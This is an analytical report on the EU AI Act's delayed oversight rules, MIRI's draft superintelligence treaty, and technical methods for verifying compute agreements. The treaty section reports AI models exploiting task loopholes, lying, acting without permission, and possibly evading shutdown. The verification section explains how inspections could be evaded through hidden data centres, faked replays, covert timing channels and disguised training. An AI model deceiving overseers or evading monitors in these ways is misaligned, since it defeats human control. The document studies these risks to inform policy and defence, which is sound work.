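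Article 14 requires permission before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match a visitor to a list of banned fans. Both checkers will probably look at the same blurred image, so they will often make the same mistake. If each misses one false match in five, both will probably miss more than the one in 25 expected if their mistakes were independent. The act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

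The requirement for a second checker does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exception.

One part of the act has applied since February 2025. It normally requires police to get authorisation from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in public places. In an emergency they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. The authorisation covers the use of the system, so police don't need a new one for each match.

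It is also unclear how authorities will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can show that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would know when to press it. Practitioners interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stressed that overseers need AI literacy as well as training and authority. The 2026 amendment weakened the act's general duty on literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

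### How the start date moved

The timetable below combines the official text of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with the European Parliament's guide, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
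| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss a second deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes a postponement |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approve it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the amendment |
| **2 August 2026** | **Original start for stand-alone high-risk systems** |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| **2 December 2027** | **New start for stand-alone high-risk systems** |
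| **2 August 2028** | **New start for high-risk AI in products** |

The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for products. The earlier new date is more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

The wording of Article 14 did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Articles 11 and 17. But the Commission can now limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws provide equal protection, and must specify these cases by August 2027.

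Older systems may escape the rules for much longer. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launched hiring software in November 2027 could sell it for years without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The 2024 act already exempted older systems, but the delay lets products launched over another 16 months qualify. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the start date and avoid major updates.

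### Missing standards and competitiveness

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance, and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Standards turn a phrase like "effectively overseen" into specific design and testing requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law.

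This problem was real, but the EU didn't have to wait. The act's duties don't depend on the standards, so companies could have complied without them, though with higher costs and less certainty. The EU could also have kept the August date and enforced the rules leniently at first. It had to weigh the costs to companies against the harm unsupervised systems might do to people, and arguments about competitiveness affected how it weighed them.

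Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" around the amendment. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only given itself more time.

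The competitiveness argument is weaker here than for weapons. The AI Act applies to any company that sells a high-risk system in Europe, so an American supplier of hiring software would face the same rules there as a German one. European companies would be at a disadvantage mainly in other markets, or if they had to spend money on compliance that foreign rivals could spend on research. That cost may matter to a small company, but it is far less serious than the danger of losing a war because the enemy's weapons act faster. The EU still postponed the rules, which suggests that fairly modest competitive pressure can delay a permission rule that is also hard to implement.

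### Why rules arrive late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called **Collingridge's dilemma**. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

With the AI Act, EU lawmakers had trouble both predicting how AI would develop and regulating it once it was in use. The 2021 proposal classified AI by its use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and Parliament and the Council had to add one. By 2025 the rules for high-risk systems were settled, but companies already had products on the market and could point to the cost of changing them.

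The EU also took more than three years to turn the proposal into a published act, but only eight months to pass the postponement. A deal on the postponement was expected in April 2026, but a dispute about which products to cover delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The August deadline probably helped to end the dispute, since without a deal the high-risk rules would have taken effect as scheduled.

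A shortage of experts also causes delays. National authorities, standards committees and testing bodies all need people who understand AI, but the companies they oversee can usually pay more. Companies and consultancies also supply many of the experts who write the standards. There is no good evidence that they slowed the work deliberately. But the missing standards were the best argument for companies that wanted a pause, so lobbyists can influence a law long after legislators have passed it.

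The lag varies by rule. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Legislators expanded the amendment to ban AI systems that produce such images, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, within a year of the scandal. The harm was obvious, few companies wanted to defend the practice, and no government expected to fall behind its rivals by banning it. Rules requiring human oversight of hiring software have none of these advantages. The harm is harder to see, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the decision was automated.

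Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. The AI Act does this to some extent. The Commission can add uses to most parts of the high-risk list without a new act. An addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. But the Commission can't use this power to bring forward the date when oversight becomes compulsory.

### How far AI moves during the delay

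The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 19 points during the 16-month postponement. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best model by 5 points when it set a record in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

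AI progress may also be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, 16 months would bring as much progress as 32 months at the earlier rate. The estimate covers only one company, and many real jobs are not well specified.

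Neither measure shows how much harm the delay will do. A bank that used the same scoring formula in 2021 and 2027 would need the same oversight in both years, however much the best models had improved. The delay matters more for systems that take on new kinds of work as models improve. A company that used AI to rank job applications in 2021 might, by 2027, let an agent interview candidates, reject most of them and negotiate pay with the rest. Its staff would have had much less practice overseeing that work, and the legal duty would still be new.

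### Whether technology-neutral rules age better

Many lawyers reply that legislators can avoid this problem by regulating effects instead of technologies. Article 22 supports them, because it applies to any automated decision that seriously affects a person, regardless of how the credit score or language model behind it works. The rule essentially dates from 1978, and it still covers software written this year.

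AI agents are a harder test of the two European rules. The table shows how each would apply to an agent that acted without human involvement, assuming the rules for high-risk systems were already in force.

| Action | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a job applicant | Covered | Covered |
| Cutting off a family's electricity over an unpaid bill | Covered | Probably not covered |
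| Paying a corporate supplier four million dollars | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deleting a company's only copy of its designs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Choosing a target in a war | Not covered | Not covered |

The neutral rule works better in the electricity example. A power cut seriously affects the family, so Article 22 applies, while the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly include debt collection by an energy company. But Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, so it doesn't cover the payment or the deleted designs, although a company might reasonably want a person to approve both. A technology-neutral rule can still be designed mainly to prevent unfair decisions about people.

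Agents also make it harder to identify the decision. An agent might take 200 steps to fill a job, including choosing where to advertise, discarding incomplete applications and drafting a shortlist, before a manager picks one of three finalists. By then the agent has already excluded almost everyone. Under the SCHUFA judgment, an earlier automated step can count as a decision if it largely determines the outcome, but a rejected applicant would still have to find out which step that was.

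The AI Act relies on what a provider intends its system to do, which suits a hiring program better than a general-purpose agent. If the provider sells the agent as an office assistant and an employer uses it to reject applicants, the employer may have to take on the provider's duties. If the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it need not help the employer comply under the European Union's amendment. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, as an example of emerging technologies that no other code covers.

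Neutral rules probably stay relevant for longer, but somebody has to decide what they mean for each new technology, which also causes delay. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, by which time SCHUFA had, by its own account, already erased the score.

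## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The European Union postponed its rules on human oversight while AI went on improving. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want governments to stop that improvement. They have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of artificial superintelligence. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

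MIRI researchers published the first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised it that November.

### What the draft bans

The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances toward it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could do this, so the draft limits computation. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The limits on training are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that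 chips perform.

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs that modify existing models |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in monitored facilities |

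Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that they would take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under three hours. Countries would therefore have 120 days to find all their clusters larger than 16 H100s and bring them under monitoring.

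These limits are well below current practice. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running these models but could not train successors on the same scale.

Under the revised draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. In the first version, a new international agency would have reviewed these runs, and a run would have counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days or ask for more time.

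Limits on computation would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, results that now take 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in just over four years, and 16 chips could produce them in a week. The draft would therefore ban or monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. The first version also restricted research into any kind of AI other than machine learning. The revised version allows work on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

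Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies. They also concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

### Outsiders, leavers and the use of force

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-member countries. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

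If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. They would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and stop once the threat ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

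A single member could do all this, including bombing a data centre, without anyone's permission, although the draft requires two governments' permission to train a medium-sized model. The agreement's council would review the action afterwards. In the revised version, however, the council starts with just the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

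Requiring consensus would also weaken inspections. In the first version, a majority of a 15-member council could order a surprise inspection of a suspected site. In the revised version, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on whistleblowers, its own spies and the routine monitoring of declared sites.

### Why the drafters do not rely on permission for each action

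A permission rule works only if the system waits for an answer and the approver can judge the request. Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automated process, not from code that developers write line by line. Nobody can tell from these numbers how the model will act in a new situation. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. A memo from MIRI adds that people may be unable to shut AI agents down, because the agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control.

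Suppose an AI system asks to make 300 changes to the software that runs a power grid, and engineers approve each one because it looks like routine maintenance. If the system understands the grid far better than they do, they cannot tell whether the changes, taken together, would let it cut the power. Their approval would be a formality even if they had a week to review each request.

The system might also act without asking permission. Aguirre (2026) writes in *Statement* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in summer 2026. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The incident is evidence that agents can act without permission, but not that people would be unable to stop them.

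The drafters assume much of what is in dispute. By their definition, a superintelligence could destroy humanity, but whether it would, or would ignore a refusal of permission, depends on how developers train and contain it. A very capable system might still reliably wait for approval. Some researchers also hope to get useful safety work from AI systems they do not fully trust. Scher and colleagues think this is unlikely to work but acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view of the problem.

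They reply that governments don't need to be certain, because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. Opinion is more divided than this suggests. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI itself is much more pessimistic, and its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome. Even a 10 percent risk would justify drastic measures if the halt removed most of it and did not create a comparable danger.

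One of the draft's assumptions may already be out of date. In 2025 the drafters thought that existing models were too weak to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and that companies could therefore safely keep running them. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control what models do as well as how companies train them. Anthropic already expects its future models to meet the company's own threshold for speeding up AI research, so a halt agreed now might also need limits on what models do.

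### Treaties that wait for a condition

A treaty can also be written to take effect only when named rivals have joined, which changes the incentive to sign. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that held back alone got −2, a state that raced alone got 10, and each state got 6 if both held back. Now suppose that the halt binds neither state until both have ratified it.

| | Rival signs | Rival stays out |
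|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 6 | 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

Under this condition, signing can no longer leave a state worse off, even if it signs first. A state also can't get the payoff of 10 by staying out, because its rival would then be free to race as well. But once the treaty is in force, a member could get the 10 by cheating, so the treaty still needs verification.

The more states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, the less likely it is to take effect. If 44 had to ratify, as with the nuclear test ban, and each was 98 percent likely to do so, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41 percent. Requiring only the United States and China to ratify would make it easier for the treaty to take effect, but would leave every other country free to race toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company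 would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

MIRI's draft makes staying out less attractive by withholding chips and threatening force, rather than by setting such a condition. If that lowered the payoff for racing alone from 10 to 5, a state that expected its rival to join would want to join too. The threat would probably work better on smaller states than on the United States or China.

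Another possible condition is a **danger threshold**, such as a test showing that a model can do most AI research by itself. Governments could sign a treaty with this condition without agreeing about the risk. A government that doubts the threshold will ever be reached would expect signing to cost it little. If a halt would cost it $1 trillion and it sees a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold, its expected cost is $50 billion. A government that thinks the threshold is likely to be reached would expect to pay more, but would also see more danger to avoid.

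The weakness of this design is the trigger. A developer would have a reason to avoid the test or to stop just short of it, and even tests done honestly can give unclear results, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. The country in the lead when the trigger was reached would also have the most to lose by stopping. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and because chips will have spread further by then.

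MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a compromise in which governments would first build the technical and legal means to stop AI development, which MIRI calls an "Off Switch", and halt later. This seems more practical than a trigger alone, because a halt does little good if nobody can check it, and the checks take time to build. But the annotated draft advises against delaying the halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

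*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban developing models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build them safely. It is stricter than MIRI's draft in one way, because it would also ban using models above the limit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead considers having countries build advanced AI together. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

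### Who supports a halt

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as control nuclear launches. That deadline is now less than four weeks away, and no such agreement is in sight. A month after the call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Neither text asked its supporters to accept inspections or the use of force.

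Polls have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence one day with people who never would. In January 2025 the pollster YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60 percent supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Neither question mentioned drawbacks, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The polls are evidence that the goal is popular, but only weak evidence of support for a treaty like MIRI's.

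Governments have mostly endorsed general principles. Aguirre reports that in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that Trump also dismissed worries about AI safety after Amodei called for a slowdown. In Shenzhen, Trump accepted only minimum guardrails.

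*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that some legislators in the United States and Britain want to ban superintelligence and have drafted bills. The American bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower threshold than MIRI's, and some models already on sale might meet it.

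On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is the kind of development the draft treaty is meant to stop. China's leaders may well share some of the drafters' fears, but they would need to go much further to let American inspectors veto Chinese training runs.

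The drafters don't expect a quick agreement. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. The 2025 paper outlines a process that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only then sets binding limits. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would fit an early step.

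### Objections and the drafters' answers

Critics can object that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and control access to computing, and the United States and China could amend the text without the consent of other members, such as India or Brazil. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a controllable superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever built it, perhaps as few as one to ten people. That is a reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but it doesn't justify replacing the first version's 15-member council with a council of two.

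A halt would also mean **lost benefits**. The treaty would keep existing models in use and allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, but its drafters admit that the world would still forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Investors in Anthropic's public offering were presumably paying for future models that the agreement would forbid. If the halt lasted decades, people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. How much these losses matter depends mainly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

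The **risk of war** is a harder objection to answer. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition against a shared threat. The drafters argue that a credible threat of force would deter countries that wrongly saw superintelligence as a prize, so members would rarely need to carry it out. But a country outside the agreement has not promised not to retaliate, and it may have nuclear weapons.

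The precedents that the drafters cite are not reassuring. One is the 1998 bombing of Iraq over weapons programmes that, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended by 1996, so force can follow from a mistake about what the other side is building. Another is the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The same two countries attacked Iran again eight months later, in a much larger war, so limited strikes may not settle the matter.

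The last objection is that a member could run a **secret project**. The drafters would use intelligence services and inspections to look for one, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They concede that leaders might one day have to choose whether to tolerate the risk of a hidden project or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would be very hard to deter. If it valued the gain from cheating at 594 in the earlier formula and the loss stayed at 6, deterring it would require a 99 percent chance of detection. A government that shared the drafters' fears would have no reason to cheat, because it would expect success to kill everyone, including its own members. The agreement would therefore need its best monitoring in the countries least convinced of the danger.

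## Checking compliance through chips and data centres

MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to monitor every cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), addresses an easier problem, describing six ways for one country to check how another uses thousands of AI chips over several months. It leaves out smaller operations partly because they could run on gaming cards. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a government that wanted to account for tens of AI chips would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly gathered that many gaming cards.

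### Why large-scale AI is hard to hide

Training a leading model requires data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Data and algorithms fit on a drive that one person can carry, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are easier to account for because they are fairly specialised and large numbers of them fill a building. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3 billion. They also draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about the average use of 58,000 American homes.

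Fewer than 20 factories can make such chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI study. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. According to both studies, this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, which a state could build underground or disguise. The millions of chips already in use are harder to trace, because nobody has kept a central record of where they went.

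### What inspectors have to establish

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a country declares its large chip clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- the chips really did the declared work
- that work follows the rules
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work
- the country has no hidden clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch undeclared work on known chips 95 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time. The government would build the hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught would be 30 percent, below the 40 percent needed in the earlier example. Better power meters in the declared data centres would not raise that chance.

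Each of the six layers could in principle establish all four things by itself, so several weak layers might add up to a strong one. Three layers that each had a 20 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 49 percent chance if they failed independently. They might not, since a government trying to evade one layer would probably prepare for the others too. But the layers can also strengthen each other. For example, a government that tampers with chips needs engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal the tampering.

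### Security features in the chips

The first layer uses functions built into the AI chips. **Secure boot** makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software can record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. **Confidential computing** lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data, so that inspectors learn the result without seeing the data. In a stricter version, a chip would slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. That would let inspectors disable a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

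Security features built into AI chips offer a more detailed view of what the chips do than any other layer of verification, but their security is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. The inspecting country would also have to trust the chip's designer, so American inspectors checking Huawei chips would have to rely on Huawei. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

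### Devices attached to the chips

Two other layers use separate devices, which both countries can examine before anyone installs them.

**Network taps** copy some of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it can keep only a random sample. Taps between servers are easier to install than taps between individual chips, but they capture less. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

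**Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors can use them for **compute accounting**, which means checking that the declared work explains nearly all the work the chips did. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its declared projects need 6.5 million. The other 700,000 could come from inefficient programming or from a secret project that used almost 1,000 chips all month. Inspectors would find it hard to tell which, because a chip may do from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of the useful work it could, depending on the program. A violation smaller than the inspectors' margin of error would go unnoticed.

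Compute accounting only works if the declared projects are real. To check this, inspectors would rerun random parts of them. Companies save snapshots of a model during training, so inspectors can repeat the training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. A dishonest company might submit code that loads the expected answer instead of computing it. Researchers have proposed countermeasures, such as making the company train on its data in a random order it cannot choose, but Baker and colleagues don't know which combination would be enough.

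Precise measurement might require one sensor or tap per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

### Employees, interviews and spies

The last three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group of people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 76 percent. If only 30 people knew, it would be 14 percent.

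A **whistleblower programme** has to protect people whose government may be watching them. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell from the visits who has reported something. There, employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work and say whether those parts are true.

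Inspectors would use **interviews** to look for inconsistencies in the accounts of people who do not mean to reveal anything. **Intelligence agencies** can look for violations without the other country's cooperation, though smaller countries might have to rely on the findings of a larger one.

These methods need little new technology, so governments could use them first. But a small, loyal team could defeat them, and such a team can do more as AI takes over engineering work.

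### One rule from declaration to verdict

Suppose the United States and China agree that companies may widely deploy a new large model only after it passes an agreed test for dangerous biological knowledge. A company trains a model on 20,000 chips and wants to offer it to the public.

The company first declares its chips and gives the inspectors a **hash** of each important file, including the model, its training data and its snapshots. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but it changes if anyone alters them, so the company cannot later substitute another model without the inspectors noticing. Taps and sensors record samples of the chips' activity during training and after release.

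The inspectors do their own calculations in a **trusted cluster**, a small data centre that both countries guard. The company's files can go in, but very little information can come out.

| Step | What inspectors compare | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the chips | Declared chips with those found at the site | The model, data and code |
| Training | Rerun parts of the training with the saved snapshots | The model, data and code |
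| Evaluation | The model's test result with the agreed limit | The model and the test questions |
| Deployment | Answers that users received with the tested model's answers | Users' requests |
| Compute accounting | Declared work with the sensors' measurements | The details of each project |

The comparison after release matters because a company could submit a safe model for testing and then give the public a different one. Inspectors would need fairly few samples to discover this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. By the same formula, 511 checks would give the 40 percent chance needed in the earlier example. These numbers don't depend on how many requests the company handles, but they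 hold only if each check gives a clear answer.

The result of a check might be unclear because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation comes from deliberate random choices, and some arises because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Baker and colleagues think companies could remove the variation by recording the random choices and using whole-number arithmetic. Companies would also have to store users' requests for a while, which would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of answering them but would create a privacy risk.

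In the simplest version, the trusted cluster would report only whether the company complied. That result would not show whether the test measures the danger well. The same procedure could confirm that a company deployed a model that had passed a test of whether it waits for permission, but not that a person later gave that permission.

### How soon the checks could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that verification will be difficult. It assumes that companies can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly make each chip more useful, and that armies and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover.

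They still conclude that countries could verify many AI agreements today, though these are mostly agreements to share knowledge or pool resources. They conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which would include the evaluation rule above, but could after five years of serious effort.

The three studies differ on how soon each method could work.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
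|---|---|---|---|
| People and inspections | Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to depend on alone | Inspectors could start counting chips immediately |
| Features in chips | Probably insecure now, and may require new chips | Existing features could spread rapidly, while new ones need several years | At least two years for secure location checks |
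| Separate devices | Easier to add, but with unsolved problems | Perhaps only several months | One to two years to develop, and another to produce and install |
| Main cost | Millions of devices or replacement chips | New hardware and a shared data centre | Political, because inspectors need access |

The studies differ most over separate devices, partly because they cover different kinds. Harack and colleagues mean simple hardware with a narrow purpose, such as a device in the network. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is for a secure processor that is sealed in a case with the AI chip and could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Even so, "several months" looks optimistic, given how many problems Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

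The studies have some contributors in common, so their agreement is not fully independent. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and the MIRI study.

Money has also been scarce. In early 2025, most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues identified were receiving little or no work. One funder had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices of this kind, and another expected to spend $2–10 million on related work. The timetables depend on much larger efforts.

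### Prototypes and tests in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, found that proposals for international agreements still relied on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters built into chips and ways to check a computation without revealing it.

In June, Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design for a network tap at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors could later demand any of the original data for checking in a secure facility. A company might still run a secret project inside the data centre, but it would struggle to send the results out.

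The company could try to hide a message in the timing of its data or in technical fields that nobody normally reads. To prevent this, the device would adjust the timing and replace those fields with random values that the company and the inspectors generate together. Splitters in the optical cables would let the company confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controls, which avoids one of the worst problems with security features in chips.

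The researchers had not built the device. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They rely on guards and cameras to stop people from carrying out hard drives.

Other researchers have tested whether physical signals show if a chip is training a model or running one. Inspectors would need to distinguish the two if a treaty banned new training but let companies keep using existing models. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tried four ways of disguising training, including slowing it down and mixing it with decoy work. In one, the operator hid a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A detector with an extra rule for spotting this caught it 90 to 100 percent of the time, or 98 to 100 percent if it had learned from examples of disguised training. These results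 are good, but the researchers knew which disguises to look for.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) followed up with less encouraging results. It used 1,610 recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp to rebuild a detector of this kind. The rebuilt detector was 91 percent accurate on those recordings, compared with the 97 percent they had reported. On new recordings, the version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the hardware with other work. But it also flagged every sample of a model reading a user's prompt as training, even though reading the prompt is a normal part of answering.

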